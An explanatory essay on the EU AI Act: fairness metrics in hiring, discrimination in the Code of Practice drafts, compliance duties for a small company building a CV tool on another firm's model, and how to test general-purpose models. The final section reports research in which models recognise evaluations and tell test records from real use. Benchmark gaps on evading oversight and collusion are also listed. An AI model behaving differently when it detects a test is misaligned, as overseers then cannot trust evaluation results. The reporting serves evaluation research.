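Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. In group A, 50 are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. A screening tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, selecting 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones. It therefore selects 45 people from group A and 24 from group B.

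The employer could lower the passing score for group B until the tool selects 45 people from each group. The table shows a plausible result.

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 27 of 80 (34%) |
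| Total selected | 45 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

Selection rates are now equal, but a qualified person is more likely to be selected in group B than in group A, and an unqualified person is more than three times as likely.

Better software can't remove the conflict. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants that the tool selects and *f* the share of unqualified applicants that it selects, then:

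selection rate = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the difference in selection rates is the difference in *p* multiplied by (*t* − *f*). Here that is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. The difference disappears only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the tool selects qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate. A perfect tool would increase the difference to 30 points.

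A third measure is the share of selected candidates who are qualified. With equal error rates, 89% of those selected from group A are qualified, compared with 67% from group B. A recruiter who noticed this might come to distrust every recommendation of a group B candidate.

The law does not settle which measure to use. The 45-to-24 result could be indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify the test. But setting a lower passing score for one group could be direct discrimination, because it treats individuals differently based on their group. EU law allows positive action only within limits. All these figures also depend on who counts as "qualified". If the tool learned that from the ratings of biased managers, it would reproduce their bias even with equal error rates.

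A company can at least make these choices for a single hiring tool knowing the job, the applicants and the law. The provider of a general-purpose AI model can't, because the model has no single use for which to define a qualified applicant or a wrong answer. A translation test might check whether the model makes a doctor male when the original text doesn't state the doctor's sex. A customer service assistant should answer people equally well whatever dialect they write in. For an image generator, someone has to decide whether pictures of nurses should match today's workforce or show equal numbers of men and women. A model that does well on one of these tests may still do poorly on the others.

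This is a good reason not to require every model to meet a single fairness score, but it does little to justify telling downstream providers nothing. A model provider can run several tests, report the results by group and describe the task and measure for each. The company building the hiring tool could then see which results matter for its product and what it still has to test.

### Discrimination in the drafts of the Code

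The draft Code of Practice initially required every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess the risk of discrimination. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed "large-scale discrimination" as one of six risks to assess, alongside cyber offence and loss of control, and defined it as large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies.

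The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept discrimination on the mandatory list of risks but narrowed the definition. It covered discrimination that arises from a model's own tendencies, not from deliberate misuse, and excluded lawful free expression. One example was a model passing illegal discriminatory patterns to many systems built on it. The drafters chose the listed risks partly based on whether a model provider could assess them.

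In March 2025, the third draft of the Code of Practice moved discrimination to an optional list. CDT quotes the drafters' explanation that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The final Code of July 2025 partly reversed this. Signatories must consider fundamental rights when they identify risks, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, but discrimination isn't among the four risks they must always assess.

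The drafters' legal argument depends on the Act's definition of systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Older and weaker models discriminate too, so on this reading most bias doesn't qualify. Harm also depends heavily on use, and employers and banks already have to obey discrimination law. Some supporters also had an economic motive. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that a participant at a workshop on the Code spoke of reducing requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovations.

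CDT responds that the same definition expressly mentions fundamental rights, and that recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. It thinks the drafters should have considered how many people a model reaches as well as what is new about its abilities. It also finds gaps in the other laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies. A system built on an advanced model may not count as high-risk under the AI Act. Other groups joined the criticism in an open letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025).

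CDT also argues that greater capability can make discrimination worse. It cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against people who used it. By contrast, the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues found the largest racial gap in a small model and no significant gap in a larger model from the same family. Bias evidently has no simple relationship to capability.

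The drafters seem to have the better case on the wording of the Act. Its definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT has the better case on policy. Leaving discrimination to the laws governing how AI is used makes sense only if downstream providers get enough information to detect it, and signatories don't have to share even their bias-detection methods with those providers.

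The Code's duty to report serious incidents can cover illegal discrimination even if the signatory never tested its model for that bias.

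## A worked example: a hiring tool built on another company's model

Suppose a company with 12 employees and no model of its own wants to sell employers a tool that ranks CVs. The tool sends each CV, with the job advertisement, to a commercial language model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's over the internet. The model returns a score out of 100 and two sentences explaining it. The tool sorts the applicants by score, and a recruiter decides whom to interview.

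The company plans to start selling the tool in January 2028, a month after the rules for hiring systems begin to apply. By then it must be able to show how the tool works and whom it might treat unfairly, even though another company built the part that does the scoring.

### Who is responsible for the tool

Annex III covers AI systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which is what this tool does. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category, including those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on how well they would do a job is profiling, so the tool does not qualify even if the recruiter makes the real decision.

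The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) include practical examples for classifying systems. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July. Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

The small company is the provider of this high-risk AI system because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The model provider keeps its duties under Chapter V but has no part in the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The Act has no equivalent assessment for models, so the company cannot buy a model that has already passed one.

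For a hiring tool, the company carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. Under Article 16, it must also run a quality management system, sign a declaration of conformity, put the CE marking on the product or its documents, and register the tool. It must keep the documentation for ten years. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union extended simplified quality management from microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, to all small and medium-sized companies.

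### What the company needs and what it gets

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, November 2026) covers almost the same case. For the study, researchers in Pisa worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They assumed a recruitment system that uses another company's language model without retraining it. They broke down Articles 9 to 15, and the Act's list of technical documentation for high-risk systems, into 94 requirements, and wrote 488 questions to help a developer collect evidence on them. If each question took an hour, one person would need about 12 weeks to answer them all.

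The researchers have not yet evaluated the questions with people building a real product, so the study is better evidence of what the law requires than of how well companies cope.

The table covers five of the company's duties. Its third column is based only on the minimum documentation that Annex XII lists for companies that build on a model.

| Duty | What the company needs from the model provider | What Annex XII gives it | What is missing |
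|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Known failures and biases when the model judges people | Intended tasks; acceptable use policy | Test results and known failures |
| Data (Article 10) | Whether the training data could skew scores for some groups | Type and origin of the data, and how the provider cleaned it | The provider's checks for bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | How the model arrives at a score, and what the provider designed it to optimise for | Architecture, size, and input and output formats | Design choices and the reasons for them |
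| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Languages and CV layouts that the model handles badly | Maximum input size | Other limitations |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Error rates, how much scores vary between runs, and notice of changes | Release date and software versions | Error rates, variation and notice |

Article 53 requires the model's provider to give the company enough information to understand the model well, so the company has a legal basis for asking about known failures and languages the model handles poorly. It has a much weaker claim to information about design choices and bias checks, which only the authorities receive.

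Of these gaps, the one for accuracy matters least, though it looks the largest. A model provider's results on general tests would not show how well the model ranks applicants for a warehouse job, so the company has to measure that itself, whatever the provider discloses.

Punzi and colleagues follow the narrower reading of Article 10, so the company examines only its testing data. They ask, for example, which languages the CVs are in, who labelled them, and whether they resemble the applications that employers will receive. The company can answer all of these questions. But under this reading, nobody in the chain has a duty to correct bias in the model's original training data.

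The technical documentation is harder. One of the study's questions is whether the company can see the whole calculation behind a score, including the parts that a third party's component performs. With a closed model, it can't. The company can describe the instructions it sends, the scores it receives and the tests it ran, but not how the model produces the scores.

That also affects the employer, who must be able to explain the tool's role in a decision if a rejected applicant asks. The two sentences of reasons with each score are a poor basis for that explanation, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with the score.

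Punzi and colleagues argue that information closer to what Annex XI requires would help companies meet their high-risk duties. It would help most with design choices and known biases, since external tests give only indirect evidence of these.

### Filling the gaps

The company can replace much of what is missing with its own tests. It can score pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, as Gao and colleagues did. It can also remove one detail at a time, such as a university's name or the dates of a career break, to see which details affect the score.

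The number of pairs it needs depends on how small a bias it wants to find. In their audit, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two applicants in 5.8% of pairs and favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. A test needs about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a gap of 0.6 points, roughly what the audit found for GPT-4o-mini in the other direction, would take about 12,000 pairs if the same share of pairs got different answers.

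Even the larger test, with 24,000 CVs, would cost only €96 in fees, at 2,000 tokens per CV and an assumed price of €2 per million tokens. Checking whether the rankings are any good costs far more, because experienced recruiters have to read hundreds of CVs and judge who deserved an interview. Using an employer's past decisions instead would save money but could build old prejudices into the measure of accuracy.

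Testing can show that the model gives applicants lower scores for career breaks, but not why, and the company cannot retrain a closed model to fix this. The company can instead hide employment dates from the model, change the model's instructions or use it for a narrower task.

Test results also apply only to the version tested. Many suppliers let customers keep using a dated version of a model, which prevents the scores from shifting without warning. Eventually the supplier retires that version, and the company has to move to another one.

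The move may count as a *substantial modification*, which requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines the term as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. CERRE, a think tank, discusses a hiring tool whose vendor swaps in a newer model that significantly changes its accuracy, and concludes that whether this is a substantial modification depends on which changes the first assessment anticipated. The company should therefore plan for a replacement from the start by writing down the tests for any new model and the results it must achieve. If the company needs a new assessment, the Commission's general guide to product rules lets it reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

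Launching before December 2027 would not avoid this problem for long, because replacing the model could well count as a significant design change, which brings an older system under the high-risk rules.

A contract can cover things that tests cannot. For this tool, useful terms would include:

- written permission to use the model for ranking job applicants
- a minimum notice period, such as six months, before the supplier retires a version
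- results of the supplier's bias tests, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary
- prompt warning of newly discovered failures
- help in answering questions from a national authority.

The company may not get any of them. Large model providers usually sell API access on standard terms, and a customer with 12 employees has little bargaining power. Punzi and colleagues point out that model providers hold most of the know-how, training resources and means of evaluation, so the customer may not even know which terms to ask for. Sample clauses exist, including a 2023 set that a group of public-sector buyers drafted with the Commission's support, but a supplier can decline to use them.

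If the supplier has signed the Code of Practice, the company can also use the 14-day request procedure, which takes almost no effort. It is most likely to get an answer if it asks a precise question about one duty, such as "Article 13 requires us to describe limitations. In which EU languages does your model perform worst?" The supplier can still refuse to reveal trade secrets, and it cannot report results from tests it never ran.

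As a last resort, the company can switch suppliers. Before launch, this requires little more than a second round of tests, so the company should compare suppliers' documentation before it builds anything. After launch, it would have to rewrite its instructions to the model, repeat its tests, revise the documentation and perhaps reassess the whole product. A new supplier may not disclose more, since most large providers scored poorly in the 2025 transparency index.

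For a company this small, running its own tests on a fixed version of the model is probably the best investment, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's cooperation. The contract terms most worth negotiating are permission to use the model for hiring and notice before the model is retired, since testing can't replace either.

### Changing someone else's system

The company in this example was the tool's provider from the start. Under Article 25, others can become the provider of a high-risk AI system they did not originally build. The text below is the amended version from Osborne Clarke.

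A recruitment agency can become the provider by selling the CV tool under its own brand, although the two companies can divide the obligations differently by contract. Pinsent Masons quotes a lawyer who warns that, for this reason, a decision on whether a system is high-risk can affect others along the value chain.

A company can also become the provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool that screens outside applicants. Its human resources department then feeds in staff appraisals to judge internal promotions, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes probably make the retailer the provider. It is less clear whether the retailer becomes the provider if the department only changes the scoring weights and the cut-off in the settings menu. The vendor can reduce this uncertainty by assessing the full range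 of settings before it sells the tool.

The third way is to change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The system can be a general-purpose one, such as a chatbot.

In each case, the original supplier stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new provider. This includes sharing documentation and known failure modes and giving test access, as the Digital Omnibus spelled out. These are nearly the same items that the table above shows as missing.

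A supplier that has clearly ruled out high-risk use does not have to provide such help. DATUREX's *Recital 85* sets out the broader principle that providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with providers of high-risk ones "unless provided otherwise", and ruling out high-risk use is one such exception.

The small company can use these rights only if it bought an AI *system* rather than a bare model. CERRE considers a nearly identical recruiting tool, built on a chat system that the developer reaches through an API, and concludes that the developer becomes the provider by changing the system's purpose. The supplier of that system would have to cooperate. Many commercial APIs fall between a bare model and a system, offering a model with filters, web search and file handling. The company could argue that such a package is a system, but it should not rely on winning.

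### The written agreement

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, whether or not anyone has changed a system's purpose. The agreed information, access and other help must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art" and enable the provider to comply fully with the Act.

Until July 2026, it was unclear whether this covered model providers. The original article, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, listed suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, but not models. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* has a similar list and gives model training and testing as examples of what these inputs are for, which sounds more like contractors' work than model developers'. Article 53 also gave model providers their own disclosure duty, which one could read as exhaustive.

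The better argument was that the paragraph already covered models. It exempts open-source tools, services, processes and components "other than general-purpose AI models", an exception that would be pointless if models were not covered. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, read "components" as including models before the amendment.

Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials provisionally agreed in March 2026 to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose AI models and to make breaches punishable. The final law added "AI model" to the list in Article 25(4), so a company that supplies a model for the CV tool is now clearly covered, though Article 25 itself contains no penalty.

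Schnurr makes proposals on each of the three practical questions that remain. CERRE published the paper in a series that had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. This matters because some of the proposals would limit suppliers' duties, though the paper presents them as the author's own views.

Small companies often buy a model through a cloud computing service, so they may have no direct contract with its developer. Schnurr would require an agreement only between companies that have a contract about the high-risk system. The cloud service would get what it needs from the developer under their own contract and pass it on to the small company. This would be easier than having the small company contact every supplier, but Article 25(4) specifies little about what the developer owes the cloud service. The small company can still rely on Article 53, which requires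 the developer to inform companies that build on its model, even without a contract.

*Exclusion* is more contentious. Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. Schnurr thinks they should be able to forbid it in their terms, so that rules for hiring tools do not spread to every digital service. A supplier that advertised its model for hiring, or knowingly accepted that use, would still have to cooperate.

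This seems a fair compromise, but it means the company should read the acceptable use policy first. If the policy rules out hiring, the company has no claim to help under this approach, and the supplier could cut off access after the company has built its product. If every leading supplier ruled out hiring, the legal right to information would be of little use.

The remaining question is how much a supplier must share. Schnurr would limit requests to information needed for a specific duty, and allow broader requests where the supplier's input has more influence on the system's risks. The model does the scoring in the CV tool, so its provider should have to answer more questions than a company that converts PDFs into text.

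Trade secrets complicate this. Article 25 expressly protects them when a supplier cooperates after a change of purpose, but its paragraph on written agreements does not, and only recital 88 protects them there. For very sensitive information, Schnurr suggests giving it to a regulator, or to a trusted third party that checks it and confirms the result. The contract could provide for a third party, but sending the information to a regulator instead of the customer would need further guidance, because the supplier's duty under the Act is to the customer.

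*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a journal article on how duties are divided, uses control, foreseeability, benefit and capability as its guiding principles. In this example, they suggest that both companies should have duties, because only the model provider controls the training and the small company is better placed to foresee how employers will use the scores.

Official guidance would help most with these questions. The Commission planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June, CERRE described them as still in development. The AI Office had not published model contract terms by November, according to Punzi and colleagues. Even voluntary terms would give a small company something better to propose than its own lawyer's draft.

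### If the company uses an open-weight model

The company could instead download a model whose parameters are public and run it on its own servers. Nobody could then change or retire that copy without the company's consent, and the company could log every step. Punzi and colleagues list extra evidence that open models make available, such as analyses of which parts of a CV contributed most to a score, and tests for deterioration after a change to the model.

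However, the company might be entitled to less documentation, because a developer that qualifies for the open-source exemption does not have to prepare the Annex XII file. A licence that limits commercial use would end the exemption, but it might also prohibit the company from selling its tool.

Read literally, the Act also requires the company to have a written agreement with the developer, because Article 25(4) does not exempt open-source models. This seems hard to do in practice, since the developer may have thousands of users it has never heard of, whose only link to it is the licence they accepted when they downloaded the model. Under Schnurr's approach, the duty would not arise, because the two companies have no contract about the hiring tool. That reading is more practical, but it does not appear in the text of the Act.

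Running the model also makes the company responsible for security and maintenance that the API supplier used to handle. Punzi and colleagues stress that even open models remain hard to understand despite access to their parameters, and cite benchmark studies in which closed models perform better.

If the company fine-tunes the model on old CVs, it will almost certainly stay far below the one-third threshold for becoming a model provider. But Article 10 will then require it to examine its own training data for bias, as well as its test data. Many small companies will find it simpler to leave the model as it is and improve the instructions.

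### If an employer uses a chatbot instead

An employer might skip the hiring tool. Suppose the furniture shop's manager pastes 80 applications for a sales job into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. This does much the same thing as the CV tool, without any of the testing or documentation.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the shop's legal position depends largely on whether the chatbot provider's materials clearly exclude high-risk uses. If they do not, the chatbot provider is responsible for making the system comply, and the shop has the duties of a deployer, including informing the applicants.

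If the chatbot's provider has excluded hiring, the shop changes the system's purpose by using it to rank applicants. The shop then becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system and must complete a conformity assessment and meet all the other duties in Article 16. Because of the exclusion, the chatbot's provider doesn't have to help. A shop with one manager could hardly meet these requirements, so in practice the rule works as a ban on ranking applicants this way. Clearly telling staff not to do it would cost much less than complying.

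Some uses of a chatbot in hiring are less clear. CERRE describes staff who rank candidates themselves but use a chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and experience. It considers the law uncertain here and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. Summarising each CV in the same format seems fairly safe. A comparison that ends with a recommendation is hard to distinguish from an evaluation of the candidates, even if a person writes the final list.

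AI agents could make the question harder still. An AI office assistant with access to email and personnel files might sort job applications as one step in a larger task, even though nobody asked it to assess candidates. CERRE finds Article 25 poorly suited to such cases because the rule is written for situations where someone chose to use the system for hiring.

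## Measuring and documenting what a general-purpose model does

The model's provider has to describe how the model behaves across every task customers might find for it, whereas the company selling the CV tool only has to measure how it performs one task. Article 53 requires the provider to document its tests and their results, and to give companies that build on the model a good understanding of the model's limitations. The article does not specify how to test the model or how reliable the results must be.

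Test results are harder to generalise for a general-purpose model than for an ordinary product. If a lift's brakes hold when an engineer loads the cabin to its limit, they will also hold with lighter loads. But a tester cannot conclude that a language model which answers one question correctly will answer a similar one correctly. People can type anything into the model and it can reply with anything, so a test covers only a tiny part of what could happen. What counts as a failure also depends on the use. Making up a patient's name is a serious fault in a summary of a medical letter, but not in a short story.

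Small changes to a prompt can also alter the result. Many tests show a model a few worked examples before the real question, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the character that separates the examples could shift accuracy by 30 percentage points. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which an extra space or a polite phrase changed models' answers, although larger models were less sensitive. Results also depend on settings such as "temperature", which many providers let customers adjust and which controls how random the choice of words is. At most temperature settings, the same question can get different answers.

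The product people use may also differ from the model the provider tested. The provider may update the model, and a downstream provider adds its own standing instructions (the system prompt), documents and tools. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advice chatbot whose operator rebuilt its library of reference documents three times in six weeks. Over that period, the chatbot's rate of made-up answers to 500 fixed questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1% without any change to the model, and nobody updated the documentation.

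### Testing the claim that a model "rarely" makes things up

A model provider may want to tell customers that its model rarely makes up details missing from the documents it receives. The maker of the furniture shop's assistant would care about this, because some order records have no delivery date. To support the claim, the provider has to define the failure, collect test cases, choose instructions and settings, score the replies and calculate the failure rate. A mistake at any step can make the documented claim misleading.

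It can be hard to define what counts as made up. "Your sofa will arrive on 12 March" is clearly made up if the record contains no date, but "Most sofas take three to five weeks" may be harmless general knowledge, or wrong for this shop. The provider also has to decide which conversations to count when calculating the error rate. Ten made-up dates in 3,000 conversations is a rate of 0.3%, but if only 100 of those conversations involved a missing date, the more relevant rate is 10%.

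Researchers have the same trouble with definitions. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a scoring method) published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They checked for *construct validity*, which means that a score is good evidence of the quality it is meant to measure. About 78% of the papers defined that quality, but 48% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately.

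For test cases, the provider might reuse a public set of questions about encyclopedia articles, because it is free and comes with answers. But order records are full of codes, abbreviations and half-finished entries, and a model that works well on tidy prose may not work well on those. Choosing test cases because they are easy to get is called convenience sampling. At least 27% of the benchmarks in the review used it, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a no-calculator maths exam, where the numbers are chosen to be easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how a model handles awkward ones. Public questions and their answers may also have been in the model's training data.

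A model's instructions can change how often it makes up information, even when the test cases stay the same. A provider might tell the model to admit when information is missing, while a shop might tell its assistant to "always give the customer a delivery estimate", which encourages it to make one up. The provider cannot test every customer's instructions, but it can try several realistic sets and report the worst result as well as the average.

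Scoring also introduces errors. Most of the reviewed benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the reply with a stored answer. If the stored answer were "no date available", the program would mark "I can't see a delivery date" as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the prompt and found that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring. When a language model judged the answers instead, results varied much less. Models may therefore be less sensitive to wording than some of the dramatic results suggest.

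AI judges can also be sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rephrasing the judge's instructions changed which model ranked first, especially on questions with a correct answer. One model's rank ranged from first to fourth.

A judge's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the model makes up a date in 1% of 3,000 replies, or 30 times. The judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the sound replies. It will flag 27 real failures and about 59 sound replies, for an apparent failure rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the judge's error rates on replies that people have already checked, then correcting the result. In this example:

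true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (2.9% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) ≈ 1%

The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If the 2% came from four false alarms in 200 human-checked replies, the judge's real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, which would put the corrected failure rate anywhere from zero to about 2.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one. For rare failures, it is safer to have people read all 86 flagged replies, plus a sample of the rest to check for failures the judge missed.

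### How much a clean result shows

Now suppose that people have read every reply in a new test and found no made-up dates in 3,000 trials. "None" sounds better than "rarely", but the true rate need not be zero. If the model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

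Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick way to get the same answer. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, but this test cannot show that. To show that the model fails less than once in a million uses, the provider would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the provider had run 300 order records ten times each, it would have 3,000 replies but only 300 different situations. The bound for a new record could then be as high as 1%. A test with no Finnish records provides little evidence about Finnish customers, however many trials it includes.

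Comparisons between groups need even more data. Suppose the maker of the CV tool tests it on 500 CVs from men and 500 from women, and the tool selects 30% of the men and 26% of the women. The 95% interval for the difference is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the selection rates and *n* is the number of CVs in each group.

| CVs per group | Difference | 95% interval |
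|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 points | −1.6 to 9.6 points |
| 5,000 | 4 points | 2.2 to 5.8 points |

With 500 CVs per group, the interval includes zero, but the data are also consistent with a gap of nearly ten points between men and women. It would therefore be true but misleading for the company to write that it found no significant difference. With 5,000 per group, chance is no longer a good explanation for the difference. The company still has to decide whether selection rates are the right measure of fairness for the job, because more data can't answer that question.

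Groups also shrink quickly when a company combines traits such as sex and age. If 50 of the 500 women are over 55, comparing older women with older men gives a margin of error of around 18 points. Testing matched pairs of CVs, as the hiring audits did, is generally more precise for the same number of CVs, but it measures the effect of changing a name or another detail rather than the gap among real applicants.

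Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A provider that copies a benchmark score into its documentation will therefore often have to calculate the uncertainty itself.

After all this, the sentence in the file might read:

> On 3,000 different English order records with no delivery date, the March 2026 version did not make up any dates (95% upper bound of 0.1%). The test used standard instructions and a temperature of 0.7, and people checked every reply. It did not cover other languages, longer conversations or customers' own instructions.

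This is much more useful to a downstream provider than "the model rarely makes things up", mainly because it shows what that provider still has to test. The Code of Practice's documentation form has no field for such a sentence, so the model provider would have to add it separately.

### Turning the Act into tests

If every provider ran the same tests, customers and regulators could compare models directly. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at a common set of tests in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They translated six of the Act's general principles into technical requirements and chose existing benchmarks for each. They then ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, nine of them open, and scored each result from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the models.

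| Model | Robustness and safety | Fairness | Transparency | Privacy and data | Society and environment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Smaller models scored poorly on robustness, and no model scored above 0.68 on fairness. The overall score is a simple average, which obscures low scores in individual columns. Mistral-7B reached 0.72 overall despite scoring 0.40 on robustness, partly because every model got nearly full marks in two of the five columns.

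The privacy scores are the least informative. The researchers tried to get the models to reveal personal data from their training, and every model got full marks because the available tests could not detect any memorised data. These scores may reflect the limits of the tests more than how well the models protect privacy. Every model scored 0 for marking AI-generated text because none had a built-in watermark.

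Other requirements had no usable test. The researchers found no measurable definition of corrigibility and no reliable way to explain why a language model gave a particular answer. As a stand-in for interpretability, they measured whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right, which is useful but does not explain its answers. They could not examine the training data because they had no access to it. They derived no requirements for models from the principle of human oversight, since oversight depends on the surrounding system.

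A provider can score low without breaking the law. The general principles are not binding, and COMPL-AI combines requirements for general-purpose AI models with requirements for high-risk AI systems, and the latter bind other companies. Guldimann and colleagues state that their software is not an official compliance audit. COMPL-AI was mainly useful for showing which of the Act's ideas researchers could measure in 2024.

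In March 2026, COMPL-AI's maintainers were rebuilding it with harder benchmarks and planned to add the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. Scores from the old and new versions are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark, according to the *COMPL-AI* page from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI. The page listed no tests for privacy or copyright.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, started with six benchmarks, most of them popular with large developers, and checked how their 194,955 questions related to the risks in the Code of Practice. MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, supplied 59% of the questions. A language model sorted the questions into 13 capabilities and nine tendencies based on the Code's lists. Its choices agreed well with human experts' on a sample of 597 questions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities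 and 0.82 for tendencies).

More than 100,000 questions had some connection with making things up, and 56,249 with discriminatory bias. By contrast, 31 dealt with offensive cyber capabilities, 17 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five with autonomy. Five categories had no questions:

- evading human oversight
- self-replication or self-improvement
- automating AI research
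- colluding with other AI systems
- conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems.

The researchers then grouped the categories under the four risks that signatories with systemic-risk models must always assess.

| Risk | Relevant questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
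| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

The figure for harmful manipulation is misleadingly high because it includes every question linked to making things up. Most of these are linked only because a model might get an exam question wrong, and failing a chemistry question has little to do with manipulating people. Only 642 questions tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The loss-of-control figure is also inflated, since most of its questions about misalignment test whether a model knows ethical theories rather than how it behaves.

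The bias questions are numerous but narrow in scope. One benchmark, BBQ, supplied 96% of them. It covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western perspective and provides little evidence of how a model would treat people with several of those characteristics at once.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of the gap. The study left out coding tests, and its six benchmarks do not include specialised tests of dangerous capabilities, such as the hacking benchmark Cybench. Developers also run private tests that a review of public questions cannot count. The study is good evidence that a provider cannot assess systemic risk with popular general benchmarks alone, but it does not show that nobody tests for these risks.

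### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with real users, but many models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. Their score measures how often a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of commercial models, the newest scored highest.

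These scores are approximate. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a provider's own traffic. The model that wrote the replies also affected whether a record looked real. The question may have prompted the models to respond to signs of a test that would otherwise have had no effect on them.

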